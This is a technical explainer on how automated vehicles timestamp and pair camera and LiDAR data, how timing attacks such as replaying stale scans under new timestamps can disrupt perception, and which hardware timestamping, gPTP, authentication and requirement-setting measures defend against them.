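# Securing sensor timestamps in vehicle perception: hardware clocks, authentication, sequence numbers and combined time sources

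## How a vehicle timestamps sensor data and pairs it for fusion

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. Automated vehicles mostly fuse camera images, which hold colour and detail, with distance measurements from LiDAR, which times the return of laser pulses. Many add radar, which measures speed well even in bad weather. The sensors work independently and send their measurements across the vehicle's internal network to a fusion computer. That computer pairs messages from different sensors and runs a perception model on them, usually a neural network that finds and tracks other road users.

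The fusion computer matches images with laser scans by comparing their timestamps. A timestamp is the time value in a sensor message, and it should equal the capture time, which is when the sensor measured the scene. If it does not, the computer can combine a current image with an older scan, even though both measurements are accurate. This is temporal misalignment, the pairing of measurements whose capture times differ by more than the system assumes.

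Faulty clocks and slow networks misalign sensor data in time by accident. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also do this on purpose, badly enough to make a simulated car collide or brake unnecessarily. Engineers defend against both by recording the time in hardware close to the sensor, using cryptography and sequence numbers, and comparing independent sources of time. Where each defence belongs depends on the route a timestamp takes through the vehicle.

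### From the sensor to the queue

A camera exposes a frame, reads the image out of its sensor chip and sends it over a serial link to the vehicle's computer. On NVIDIA DRIVE, a family of in-car computers and software for automated driving, the frame gets its timestamp only after these steps. According to NVIDIA's *Sensor Timestamping*, the operating system's camera driver records the time when the hardware signals that the full frame is in memory. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *How do I know the time delay from the camera exposure* explains that software can measure only the delays after the data reaches the processor. It cannot measure the delay between exposure and arrival because neither the sensor nor the link chips can send timestamps.

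A LiDAR fires pulses, times their returns and sends the resulting points in Ethernet packets. Many models also have their own clock and write its time into each packet. Depending on a setting, DriveWorks, the DRIVE software that reads the sensors, timestamps the points with either the time it read the packet or the LiDAR's time for the start of the packet's capture. By default, it uses the LiDAR's time, converted to the computer's clock, which NVIDIA recommends because it is closer to the moment of capture. If the conversion fails or the LiDAR supplies no time, DriveWorks uses the time it read the packet. The same timestamp field can therefore hold a time close to capture in one vehicle and the time the packet was read in another.

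Camera and LiDAR timestamps are comparable only if their clocks agree. On DRIVE Orin, one of NVIDIA's processors, camera frames get their timestamps from a hardware counter that restarts at every boot, while the LiDAR's clock follows network time. In the forum thread *What is the relationship between TSC and PTP timestamp*, a user quotes a passage of NVIDIA's developer guide which says that the hardware aligns the counter to a pulse that an Ethernet port sends once per second. The user had set up network time but still found raw counter values on the camera frames. According to an answer in *Driveworks, Orin : Camera Lidar Time Alignment via PTP*, LiDAR data arriving through a network socket gets the operating system's timestamp unless the developer turns off that default.

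Once a message has its timestamp, software carries it to the fusion program. The best-documented public example is ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, a software layer between a robot's programs and its operating system. The open-source driving software Autoware runs on it. In ROS 2, a sensor program publishes messages under a named topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them and runs a function, called a callback, on each one. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the callback may run late. The default scheduler collects the callbacks that are ready, runs them one after another to completion, and only then checks for new ones. If a message arrives just after a check, its callback has to wait for the whole batch to finish.

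The time at which the fusion program handles a message is a poor guide to when the sensor captured the data. ROS 2 can pair messages by arrival time, but *message_filters package*, the reference page for ROS's pairing software, tells developers to avoid this option because "the delays are unpredictable". Instead, the software puts each message in a queue for its sensor and uses the message's timestamp to decide how to handle it.

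### Pairing by nearest timestamp

Shahriar and colleagues note that cameras typically capture 30 to 60 frames per second and LiDARs 10 to 20 scans. The two sensors aren't necessarily triggered together, so most frames have no scan from exactly the same instant. ROS 2 has a strict synchronizer that accepts only matching timestamps, which would reject nearly all data from two free-running sensors.

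Its tolerant counterpart, ApproximateTimeSynchronizer, takes a queue length and a tolerance window from the developer. The tolerance window, which ROS calls the slop, is the largest timestamp difference at which the fusion computer still pairs two messages. In Shahriar and colleagues' formulation, the computer takes a camera message with timestamp t_C and finds the scan in the LiDAR queue whose timestamp t_L minimizes |t_C − t_L|. If this difference is no larger than the tolerance τ, the computer pairs the two messages and removes both from their queues. It uses the same rule to match a LiDAR scan with a message in the camera queue.

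Take a camera at 30 frames per second and a LiDAR at 10 scans per second, and let one scan carry the timestamp 104 ms. The neighbouring scans carry 4 ms and 204 ms. These are the camera frames around it:

| Camera timestamp | Difference from the scan at 104 ms | Within 20 ms | Within 50 ms | Within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | 71 ms | no | no | yes |
| 67 ms | 37 ms | no | yes | yes |
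| 100 ms | 4 ms | yes | yes | yes |
| 133 ms | 29 ms | no | yes | yes |
| 167 ms | 63 ms | no | no | yes |
| 200 ms | 96 ms | no | no | yes |

With a tolerance of 20 ms, the scan pairs with the frame at 100 ms, and the frames at 67 and 133 ms have no match. Two of every three camera frames go unfused because the camera produces three frames for every scan. Every scan has a match within the tolerance, since at 30 frames per second the nearest frame is never more than about 17 ms away.

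That holds as long as no frame goes missing. If the network loses the frame at 100 ms, a 20 ms tolerance leaves the scan unpaired, while a 50 ms tolerance lets it pair with the frame at 133 ms. A wider window keeps fusion running through losses and jitter but admits pairs further apart in time. Pairs too far apart are no longer useful. *The Matter of Time* (2021) illustrates this with the boxes that a detector draws around an object in the image and in the point cloud, which stop overlapping when the time difference grows too large.

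Published values are generous by this measure. The ROS tutorial *Approximate Time Synchronizer (Python)* uses a queue of 10 messages and a tolerance of 50 ms. The driving software in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) used a queue of 100 and a tolerance of 100 ms. Its synchronizer combined the outputs of three perception programs that processed the same camera image, and each program copied the image's timestamp and sequence number onto its result. This is good practice because the synchronizer then pairs results by when the camera captured the image, not by when each neural network finished. But at ordinary camera rates, a tolerance of 100 ms also lets the synchronizer combine results from neighbouring frames.

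ROS has a second matching method with a similar name. ROS's *message_filters::sync::ApproximateTime* describes a policy that needs no tolerance. It searches the queues for the set of messages with the smallest spread between earliest and latest timestamp, uses each message only once, and keeps the sets in the same order on every topic. Its output depends only on the timestamps, so network delay doesn't change the pairs, provided that messages arrive in order on each topic and the queues are long enough. The policy adds a delay of about one message interval in the default setting, because it may have to wait for the next message to prove that the current set is the best. A developer can set a maximum spread, but it is off by default. An assessor who reads "approximate time" in a design document should find out which of the two methods it means, since this one may have no tolerance window to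 check.

Neither method uses the contents of the images or point clouds. Suppose the LiDAR captured a scan at 4 ms, but its message is timestamped 104 ms. The synchronizer pairs it with the frame from 100 ms and computes a difference of 4 ms, which is within any of the windows above. The real difference is 96 ms. In their model, Shahriar and colleagues call the computed difference the reported misalignment and the real one the semantic misalignment. The fusion computer has access only to the reported misalignment, so narrowing the tolerance does not reduce the semantic misalignment.

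### How gPTP sets the clocks

The pairing rule works only if "104 ms" refers to the same moment on every device. Vehicles with Ethernet networks usually synchronize their clocks with gPTP, the profile of the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) that IEEE 802.1AS defines for vehicle and industrial networks. Shahriar and colleagues write that automotive systems often require sub-microsecond precision. A 50 ms tolerance is tens of thousands of times larger than that, so it mainly allows for the sensors' different rates rather than for errors in healthy clocks.

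One device, the grandmaster, is the clock from which all others take their time. It sends a Sync message at regular intervals, and its network hardware records exactly when each message leaves. The grandmaster sends this time in a second message, the Follow_Up, because it cannot easily add it to a message already on its way. A Sync message usually passes through one or more switches before it reaches a sensor, and it may wait in each of them behind other traffic. Every switch therefore measures how long it held the message and adds this to a correction value that travels with the time. NVIDIA's documentation for its network switches explains that each device on the way also adds the delay of the link on which the message arrived. Neighbouring devices measure these link delays separately by exchanging path-delay messages.

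For example, the grandmaster sends a Sync at exactly 10 s. The message spends 0.5 µs on the first cable, 12 µs in a switch and 0.5 µs on the second cable. The switch passes on a correction of 12.5 µs, and the LiDAR adds 0.5 µs for the second cable, so the correct time of arrival is 10 s plus 13 µs. If the LiDAR's clock showed 10 s plus 40 µs when the Sync arrived, the clock is 27 µs fast and the LiDAR corrects it. Until the next Sync, the LiDAR relies on its own oscillator.

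In the general protocol, the devices elect their grandmaster. Each candidate describes the quality of its clock in Announce messages, and the best master clock algorithm uses these to select one, so the network can recover by itself when a grandmaster fails. Carmakers mostly do without this election, since the devices in a car do not change from day to day. *Synchronizing Time with Linux PTP*, a tutorial on the common open-source implementation, explains that the automotive profile of the industry group Avnu assigns the roles in advance to shorten start-up and reduce traffic. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises vehicle software, made the same choice in its *Specification of Time Synchronization over Ethernet* (2025), which supports neither the election nor Announce messages.

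NVIDIA's *Ethernet 100M/1G Networking* describes a DRIVE development platform in which every processor and switch takes part in gPTP. A fixed table, rather than an election among the switches, determines whether each port sends or receives time. The grandmaster can be the safety microcontroller, the main processor or an external device, and it may send at most eight Sync and Follow_Up messages per second. NVIDIA's *Time Synchronization between MCU and the SoC Using gPTP* lists only one supported arrangement for synchronizing the microcontroller and main processor, with the microcontroller as the source.

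A fixed grandmaster stops an attacker from winning an election by announcing a better clock, but it does not stop anyone from forging Sync messages. It also makes the network rigid. In the forum thread *gPTP time synchronization*, a developer wanted several LiDARs on a DRIVE Orin to follow an external grandmaster that supplied the time for the whole vehicle. The grandmaster used the generic standard and the LiDARs needed an automotive profile, so the developer hoped to receive the time on one port of the Orin and pass it on through others. However, the documentation listed those ports' roles as unchangeable.

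### Tags, signatures and attackers

Anyone who can send on the vehicle's network can put any timestamp in a message, so receivers need to check where a message came from. The method that takes less computation is an authentication tag, a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. A match shows that a holder of the key made the message and that nobody has altered it since. If several devices share the key, the tag doesn't show which of them made the message, so any of them can impersonate another.

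A digital signature closes that gap because the sender computes it with a private key that no other device has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. Signatures take more computation and more space in the message, which matters for a sensor that sends thousands of packets per second. In time protocols, the tag is usually called an integrity check value, and AUTOSAR's time module has interfaces for generating it with either a shared or a private key.

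In a replay attack, the attacker resends an old, genuine message as if it were new. The attacker needs no key because the message still carries its real sender's valid tag or signature. To recognise the copy, the receiver needs the message to include a freshness value, such as a counter or a time, that changes with every message and that the tag or signature covers.

How much protection these tools give depends on the attacker. An outside attacker has access to the network but no keys, and so can record, drop, replay or delay messages but cannot produce a valid tag for a new one. An inside attacker controls a device that holds keys, such as a LiDAR with compromised software, and can use it to attach a valid tag to a false timestamp.

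### Three assumptions behind every pair

When the fusion computer accepts a pair, the result is sound only if the three trust assumptions that Shahriar and colleagues identify in current designs hold.

Pairing first requires the sensors' clocks to agree with each other, though they don't have to show the correct time of day. gPTP has no built-in cryptographic protection, so this agreement depends on nobody interfering with its messages. If a false grandmaster shifts every clock by one second, frames and scans still match, but they no longer match if only the LiDAR's clock shifts by that amount.

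The sensor must also report the correct capture time. An inside attacker can deliberately report a false one, but the time can also be wrong without an attacker, as when a camera driver stamps the frame after transfer or a LiDAR reader has fallen back to arrival times. A valid authentication tag doesn't help in either case, because the right device made the message.

Finally, the message must be genuine and recent. By default, ROS 2 does not enforce strong authentication or verify a message's source, so a program with access to its network can publish to the LiDAR's topic, and it may send a real scan recorded some seconds earlier. If the scan kept its original timestamp, the fusion software would find no camera frame close enough to pair with it. The scan becomes dangerous when the sender can give it a new timestamp. An authentication tag that covers both the timestamp and the points prevents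 an outside attacker from doing this.

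## Setting the requirement: how much timing error perception tolerates and who could cause it

An engineer specifying a vehicle's timestamps has to decide how much timing error to allow and which attackers the system must prevent from exceeding that limit. The limit depends on how far the surroundings move during an error of that length.

### From milliseconds to metres

If the fusion computer pairs an image with an older scan, each object's position relative to the vehicle will have changed by their relative speed multiplied by the time difference. For a parked car, the relative speed is the vehicle's own speed, and for oncoming traffic it is the sum of both speeds.

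| Time error | Parked car, vehicle at 50 km/h | Parked car, vehicle at 100 km/h | Oncoming car, both at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| 10 ms | 14 cm | 28 cm | 56 cm |
| 1 ms | 1.4 cm | 2.8 cm | 5.6 cm |
| 1 µs | 0.01 mm | 0.03 mm | 0.06 mm |

Turning adds to this even at low speed. A vehicle that turns at 30 degrees per second, a plausible rate at a junction, rotates its sensors by 3 degrees in 100 ms. A parked car 50 m away then appears to shift sideways by 2.6 m, more than its own width.

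Whether such a shift matters depends on how precisely the perception model has to place an object. Researchers usually measure this by intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (2025), Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues counted an object as found only if this ratio exceeded 0.5. For two equal boxes of length L, one of them shifted lengthwise by d, the ratio is (L − d)/(L + d). It stays above 0.5 only while d is less than L/3, which is 1.5 m for a car 4.5 m long. A vehicle passing a parked car at 100 km/h covers that distance in 54 ms, and two cars approaching each other, each at that speed, cover it in 27 ms. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the times fall to about 29 and 14 ms. A real detector has less room for timing error because its boxes are already imperfectly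 placed.

On this estimate, errors of tens of milliseconds can make a detection useless, while an error of 1 ms hardly matters. Vehicle networks aim to synchronize clocks to better than a microsecond, which is thousands of times finer than fusion needs. Finkenzeller and colleagues expect sub-microsecond synchronization to suffice for every sensor's update rate. This gap helps security because an attacker has to push the clocks far outside their normal error before perception suffers, so a monitor can raise an alarm well before then without reacting to ordinary noise.

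The limit applies to errors in the timestamps, not to differences between correct ones. A scan and the nearest camera frame are normally up to 17 ms apart, in which time a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 46 cm, but software can compensate for a difference it knows about. Shahriar and colleagues note that Autoware and Apollo, another driving system, process each sensor's data separately and then bring the results to a common time using methods such as Kalman filters, which predict how objects move between measurements. These methods take the time difference from the timestamps, so a false timestamp makes them correct by the wrong amount.

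### What one late frame did in experiments

Shahriar and colleagues first tested their attack, DejaVu, on recorded data by giving perception models an image or scan from up to five frames earlier. Two models detected objects in three dimensions, MVXNet on the KITTI recordings from Karlsruhe and BEVFusion on the nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. A third, MMF-JDT, tracked cars through the KITTI recordings. All three used their published weights and were not retrained for late data.

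Detection was scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is out of 100 and falls when a model misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or puts them in the wrong place. With the LiDAR one frame late, MVXNet's score for cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7 and BEVFusion's from 88.8 to 30.5. With the camera one frame late, BEVFusion lost only 7.4% of its score. When the LiDAR was five frames late, plots of the predictions showed boxes shifted towards the objects' past positions and some objects with no box. This helps to explain why the LiDAR delay did more damage, as the models took positions mainly from the LiDAR, even when the image contradicted it.

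"One frame" is a different length of time in each dataset. KITTI has ten synchronized images and scans per second, so MVXNet failed at a delay of 100 ms. nuScenes has about 20 LiDAR sweeps per second but only two annotated moments, according to the documentation of the dataset converter py123d. Its cameras run at 12 Hz, according to the data-labelling company Scale AI. A frame could therefore mean 50 ms, 83 ms or 500 ms, and Shahriar and colleagues don't specify which they used. 500 ms seems the most likely, because only the annotated moments have true positions to score against, and at 50 km/h a 50 ms delay shifts a parked car's apparent position by only 0.7 m. Without knowing the frame length, an engineer can't convert the BEVFusion result into a tolerance in milliseconds.

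Delaying both sensors by one frame lowered BEVFusion's score to 9.6, below its score when only the LiDAR was delayed. The image and scan matched each other but were both out of date, so the model's output was presumably accurate for the earlier moment but wrong for the present. In a tracking test by Shahriar and colleagues, MMF-JDT's accuracy fell by only 1.4% when both sensors were delayed by the same five frames, but by 60.5% when the delays varied at random. The two tests differ in model, dataset and metric, so they don't settle how much harm a shared delay does, but they are a reason to limit the age of the data as well as the timing disagreement between sensors.

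The camera mattered more for tracking than for detection. A delay of three camera frames (300 ms in KITTI) cut tracking accuracy for cars by 73% and made the tracker confuse one car with another more often. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a tracker relies on image texture to recognise the same car again and needs an exact three-dimensional box less.

These tests assume that an attacker can get late data past the synchronizer. To test this step, Shahriar and colleagues built a small automotive Ethernet network from Raspberry Pi computers and a switch that supports precise time. One computer replayed camera images, another replayed LiDAR scans, and a third paired them with the ROS 2 synchronizer, typically with a tolerance of 100 ms. When the LiDAR computer stamped current scans five seconds ahead, the synchronizer paired them with the wrong images. A fourth computer announced a better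 clock and became the grandmaster. A fixed grandmaster would prevent that takeover.

To test the effect on driving, they ran Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo. The attacker impersonated the vehicle's three LiDARs and published old scans under new timestamps. In one run the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at a junction. In another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which made it strike a kerb. However, Autoware detected objects mainly with LiDAR in this set-up and used its only camera for traffic lights. The crashes are therefore better evidence of what stale LiDAR data can do than of what happens when a fusion model combines an image with the wrong scan.

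Shahriar and colleagues did not test the attack on a real vehicle, where sensor noise and actuator delays could change the result. They assume an attacker with access to the internal network and detailed knowledge of its sensors and layout. Random network delays could make the timing harder for the attacker to control. The recordings also have lower frame rates than many real-time systems, and at a higher rate, a one-frame delay is shorter and does less damage.

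### Which sensor matters more, and does the fusion design help?

Finkenzeller and colleagues studied whether the stage at which an algorithm combines sensor data affects how much timing error it tolerates. They compared four published algorithms on four scenes from KITTI: city traffic, a left turn past parked cars, a highway and a residential street. The available annotations limited them to five samples per second, so the shortest delay they could test was 200 ms. The table gives the results for city traffic as recall, the share of real objects that each algorithm found.

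| Algorithm | What it combines | Both on time | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Raw data (early fusion) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| EPNet | Features from each sensor (deep fusion) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| CLOCs | Object proposals from each sensor (late fusion) | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | LiDAR points in regions chosen from the image (multi-stage fusion) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

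On average, late LiDAR data did more harm than late camera data, and Finkenzeller and colleagues suggest protecting the LiDAR first. The designs differed, though. EPNet depended heavily on the LiDAR, whereas CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet did about equally badly when either sensor's data was late. These two process at least one sensor's data separately before combining it with the other's, and by then the original data that could have exposed the error is no longer available.

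The left turn shows the effect of rotation: a LiDAR delay of 200 ms cut EPNet's recall from 0.96 to 0.02, although the vehicle drove at only about 30 km/h and nothing else moved. A requirement based only on fast traffic would miss this case.

Longer delays didn't always do more damage. On the highway, EPNet's recall fell to 0.55 when the camera was 400 ms late but was 0.79 when it was 1,600 ms late. Finkenzeller and colleagues explain that after a long enough delay, a different vehicle may have taken the first one's place. The algorithm then finds a car in both inputs, and the score doesn't depend on whether it is the same car. A tester who tries only one long delay could therefore overestimate how robust a model is.

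An earlier paper, *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024), found that a camera-LiDAR detector was moderately robust to misaligned images but especially sensitive to misaligned LiDAR data. Three groups therefore agree that three-dimensional detection is usually more sensitive to timing errors in the LiDAR than in the camera. The main exception is Shahriar and colleagues' result for tracking, which a vehicle also needs, so the limit on camera timestamp error can't be much looser than the limit for the LiDAR.

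Studies disagree on how well early fusion tolerates delay. Finkenzeller and colleagues judged it the most robust type because a model with all the raw data can use one sensor to make up for the other. Their early-fusion model, VirConv-L, lost less than a tenth of its recall in city traffic at a delay of 200 ms. But MVXNet, which Shahriar and colleagues also class as early fusion, lost almost 90% of its score when the LiDAR data was 100 ms late. The metrics differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Finkenzeller and colleagues tested only one algorithm of each type, so VirConv-L may owe its robustness to some other part of its design. An engineer should test the model that will run in the vehicle, increasing the delay in small steps, rather than rely on its category.

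### How to define misalignment

A requirement also needs a definition of misalignment that doesn't count intended time differences as errors. *Sync or Sink?* offered the first formal definitions of temporal robustness, or how much a fusion result changes when the measurements' capture times change. In these definitions, misalignment is the largest time difference between any measurement and a single reference point, the moment when all the sensors should ideally have measured. One definition fixes this point in advance, and two others, a strong and a weak version, take it from the time span of the measurements.

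*Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) revised this approach because many systems deliberately combine measurements from different moments. In its example, a camera runs at 10 Hz and a LiDAR at 5 Hz, and the software averages the detections from two images taken 100 ms apart, then fuses the result with one scan. Any reference point is at least 50 ms from one of the images, so a perfectly timed system has a misalignment of 50 ms under the old definition. A system with 1 ms of jitter has 51 ms, which makes the real error hard to see.

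An alignment set avoids this by specifying where each measurement should be relative to the others. Each constraint gives the intended time of a measurement s as a weighted sum of other measurements' times plus a fixed offset θ. The misalignment is the actual time minus the intended time:

M = t_s − Σ w_r · t_r − θ

If the scan belongs midway between two images, both weights are ½ and θ is zero. For images at 0 and 100 ms and a scan at 51 ms, M is 51 − 50 = 1 ms, which is the actual error. In a test with 100 ms of jitter, the matching alignment set gave a mean position error of 0.25 m, while the old definition gave an estimate of 0.36 m for the same system. An engineer relying on the higher estimate might demand better clocks than the vehicle needs.

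Timing constraints can be relative or anchored. Relative constraints compare measurements only with each other, so they ignore a delay that affects every sensor equally. Anchored constraints compare each measurement with a fixed moment and count the whole delay. For security, it makes sense to set both limits, because a relative limit protects the pairing of measurements and an anchored limit detects an attack that makes all the data equally old. The false grandmaster that shifts every clock by the same amount also satisfies a relative limit, and detecting it requires a reference outside the vehicle's network.

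For smaller timing errors, with misalignments of up to 100 ms on KITTI data, the same experiments by Kuhse and colleagues found mean position errors of 0.25 to 0.32 m, depending on the definition. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.80 and 0.83. These milder results are not directly comparable with MVXNet's collapse at the same 100 ms. Kuhse and colleagues compared the fused result with what the same software produced from aligned data, not with the true positions, and some of their samples had no misalignment.

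To get finer steps, they interpolated the images and LiDAR boxes of one 8.5-minute drive. With jitter of up to 25 ms, the mean position error was 0.12 m and the F1 score 0.83. The position error is small, as the conversion from time to distance would suggest, but roughly one detection in six still had no match in the aligned result. The distance an object moves is therefore only a first estimate of how much timing error a model tolerates, because small shifts can also determine whether the software matches two detections at all.

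### Who can make the timestamps wrong

Every attacker in these studies first needs access to the vehicle's internal network. Shahriar and colleagues list three ways to get it: a physical connection, for example through the diagnostic port; a remote attack on the infotainment, telematics or update system; and malicious hardware or software from a supplier. Finkenzeller and colleagues add that the compromised computer need not take part in sensor fusion. An attacker with this access can have three capabilities, each of which breaks a different assumption behind the pairing of messages.

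| Capability | Access it needs | Assumption it breaks | Effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the clocks | The network that carries gPTP messages | The sensors' clocks agree | A computer on the test network became grandmaster |
| Falsifying timestamps | A compromised sensor unit | The sensor reports the correct capture time | The synchronizer paired scans with the wrong images |
| Impersonating a sensor | The software network, such as ROS 2 | The message is genuine and recent | The simulated vehicle crashed or braked unnecessarily |

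An attacker who disturbs the clocks does not need to interfere with sensor messages. Authenticating the clock messages stops an outside attacker from forging them, but not from delaying them. Finkenzeller and colleagues consider an attacker who can delay messages but not alter them. If the sensor timestamps its data before sending it, an attacker who delays the data must also disturb the clocks, because otherwise the receiver could detect the delay from the timestamp.

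Falsifying timestamps on a compromised sensor unit takes more access than impersonating the sensor, because the attacker must control that particular device. Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who has that control. In ROS 2's default configuration, an attacker can impersonate a sensor without controlling it.

An attacker may also sit between the sensor and the fusion program. In the follow-up paper *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has compromised a control unit or a copy of the ROS 2 software on the route to fusion, and changes the timestamps but not the images or scans. The sensor itself, or something very close to it, has to create the authentication tag or signature, because authentication that starts after the compromised point protects timestamps that are already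 false.

### What a sound clock must do

"The clocks agree" is too vague for a specification. Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, divide the behaviour of an ideal clock into four properties that an engineer can test separately:

- It never goes backwards.
- It runs at a constant rate.
- Its rate matches that of the reference clock.
- It counts from the same starting point as the reference clock.

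They match these with three kinds of attack. In "time travel", the clock jumps backwards or forwards, which violates the first and last properties. A backward jump can also break pairing software that relies on message order. In "time warping", the clock runs faster or slower than the reference, so the error grows. Uncorrected, a clock that runs 0.1% fast is 1 ms wrong after one second and 100 ms wrong after 100 seconds. The third kind, increased uncertainty, makes the rate fluctuate while the long-term average stays roughly right. A test of only the average offset over a long drive could miss it.

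In one of their case studies, on vehicle perception, an attacker with privileged access to the vehicle's software makes each sensor system's clock run at a different pace. The attacker doesn't need to know machine learning or be near the vehicle. Because the attack involves no malicious network messages, protecting gPTP would not prevent it, and the clock inside each device needs its own protection.

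All four properties describe only the clock, but a sensor message can carry a wrong capture time even when the clock is perfect. The specification therefore needs separate limits for clock error, the delay between capture and timestamp, and the age of the data when the fusion computer uses it.

### From threats to requirements

Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, to decide which of these attacks a design must withstand. Its threat analysis and risk assessment starts with an asset, such as the integrity of the LiDAR's timestamps, and the harm that could follow from compromising it, such as a collision with an oncoming truck. The analyst then describes how an attacker could cause that harm, for example by entering through the infotainment system and impersonating the LiDAR, and rates the severity of the harm and the feasibility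 of the attack.

Analysts commonly rate an attack's feasibility by the time, skill, equipment, access and system knowledge it takes. DejaVu's need for detailed knowledge lowers the rating, and a software network without authentication raises it. Because the attack hasn't been tested on a real vehicle, its feasibility is somewhat uncertain, but the collision is no less severe. If the resulting risk is unacceptable, the analyst sets a security goal, such as preventing an outside attacker from getting a false LiDAR timestamp into fusion. Engineers then turn the goal into testable technical requirements.

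Suppose a carmaker allows a displacement of 30 cm for an oncoming car when both vehicles travel at 100 km/h. At that closing speed, the time difference between a frame and a scan may be wrong by at most about 5 ms. This limit covers the combined clock errors and timestamping delays of both sensors, and tests of the actual perception model may show that it needs to be tighter. The clock error in a healthy gPTP network is less than a thousandth of this limit. A camera driver that stamps the frame after the transfer to memory could add an error close to the limit, even without an attacker.

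The analysis must also establish whether the limit on timing error has to hold when an attacker controls a sensor unit. If it does, authentication alone cannot meet the requirement, and the design needs a second source of evidence about when the sensor captured its data.

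## Taking the timestamp in hardware: capture time, local clocks and drift

The 5 ms limit in the example of the oncoming car has to cover both the timestamping delay and the clock error. Timestamping in hardware shortens the delay because a device closer to the sensor reads the clock. The clock still drifts between corrections, and an attacker with enough access can change it.

### Where to read the clock

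A LiDAR can read its clock as the laser fires. According to *Time Synchronization*, a page from the LiDAR maker Ouster's manual, all measurements in its sensors share one timer with a precision of 10 ns. The accuracy of the timestamps then depends on how closely this timer follows the vehicle's time. Hesai's *Pandar128E3X 128-Channel Mechanical Lidar User Manual* (2023) specifies 1 µs or better under PTP, whereas Ouster's *OS0 Rev7 datasheet* specifies only an error below 1 ms. In practice, the error can be much smaller. In a sample reading from Ouster's gPTP instructions, the sensor's offset from the grandmaster is −14, while offsets for older models range from −250,000 to 250,000. If these values are in nanoseconds, as is usual in Linux PTP software, even the older models stay within 0.25 ms.

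Reading the clock when the data leaves the sensor is less accurate than reading it at capture. The Ouster datasheet gives a data latency of less than 10 ms, so a timestamp from the network interface could be late by nearly that much.

Cameras often have no clock of their own, but an external pulse can start the exposure. In *The Matter of Time*, the robotics company PerceptIn describes a circuit that delivers this pulse to cameras and motion sensors within a few clock cycles. Triggering the sensors from software would give less consistent timing because each sensor's driver adds a different delay. The circuit then timestamps the data where it enters the computer's chip. This happens after the exposure, but the delay is short and steady enough for software to subtract.

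In the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), a hardware signal triggered the vehicle's eight cameras ten times per second, each time the LiDAR beam passed a set angle. ROS timestamped the images on arrival and rounded the time down to a tenth of a second, which recovered the trigger time. This works only if the image arrives within 100 ms of its trigger. An image that arrives later gets the time of the next trigger, so the error jumps from almost nothing to 100 ms.

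Without a trigger, the delay can be large even if the computer's clock is right. In *FoMo*, a dataset of drives through a Quebec forest, Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for a stereo camera connected by serial link to a Jetson Orin, which is from the same processor family as DRIVE Orin. They filmed a stream of barcodes, each containing the current time, and compared that time with the camera driver's timestamp. Over 15 minutes, the driver's timestamps were late by 51 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 9 ms. Subtracting the average would remove most of the error, but the remaining variation would still often exceed the 5 ms limit. Two motion sensors connected by USB were late by 56 and 60 ms. The calculation allows for the time it took to generate each barcode, but if the screen added a further delay, the true figures are somewhat lower.

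*Interaction of Autonomous and Manually Controlled Vehicles Multiscenario Vehicle Interaction Dataset* (2024) describes a vehicle that triggered its LiDARs and cameras in hardware but timestamped their data on arrival. The team corrected the LiDAR timestamps after the drive. It had no practical way to trigger the GPS receiver or the car's own state data, and it observed delays of 0 to 30 ms in those data.

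A program can also read the clock only when it publishes the message. This adds the time spent decoding the data and waiting in ROS 2's scheduler, so the delay has no fixed upper limit. The table converts the published figures into how much closer an oncoming car gets during the delay.

| Where the timestamp comes from | Error | Change in distance, both cars at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR's clock at laser firing | 1 µs to 1 ms | 0.06 mm to 5.6 cm |
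| Data leaving the LiDAR | Up to 10 ms | Up to 56 cm |
| Arrival in ROS (GPS and car data) | 0 to 30 ms | Up to 1.7 m |
| Camera driver | 51 ms on average | 2.9 m |
| USB input (motion sensors) | 56 to 60 ms | 3.1 to 3.3 m |
| Publication by the sensor program | Arrival delay plus processing and waiting | No fixed limit |

Radar can fall anywhere in this range. PerceptIn timestamps radar data at the controller for the CAN bus, an older vehicle network that many radars use. NVIDIA offers the same option on DRIVE computers. Otherwise, the software driver reads the clock after it has received the full message. Texas Instruments (2025) describes radars that receive a common pulse and transmit simultaneously. gPTP helps generate this pulse, and its accuracy depends on the hardware that implements the protocol.

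An assessor also has to check after every update which LiDAR timestamp the software passes on. DriveWorks now uses the LiDAR's own time by default, but according to NVIDIA's *Timestamp options*, an earlier release defaulted to the host computer's time. Developers can record both times side by side.

### Which moment counts as the capture

A rotating LiDAR that makes ten scans per second takes 100 ms per scan, so a scan has no single capture time. Boxan and colleagues store a timestamp for every point and name each scan after its first point. In the vehicle with three triggered LiDARs, the corrected timestamp marks when the beam pointed to the front, which was midway through the scan for two sensors and at the start for the third. The start and middle of such a scan are 50 ms apart, ten times the limit. Even with two correct clocks, the error can therefore be large if the camera and LiDAR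 software use different conventions.

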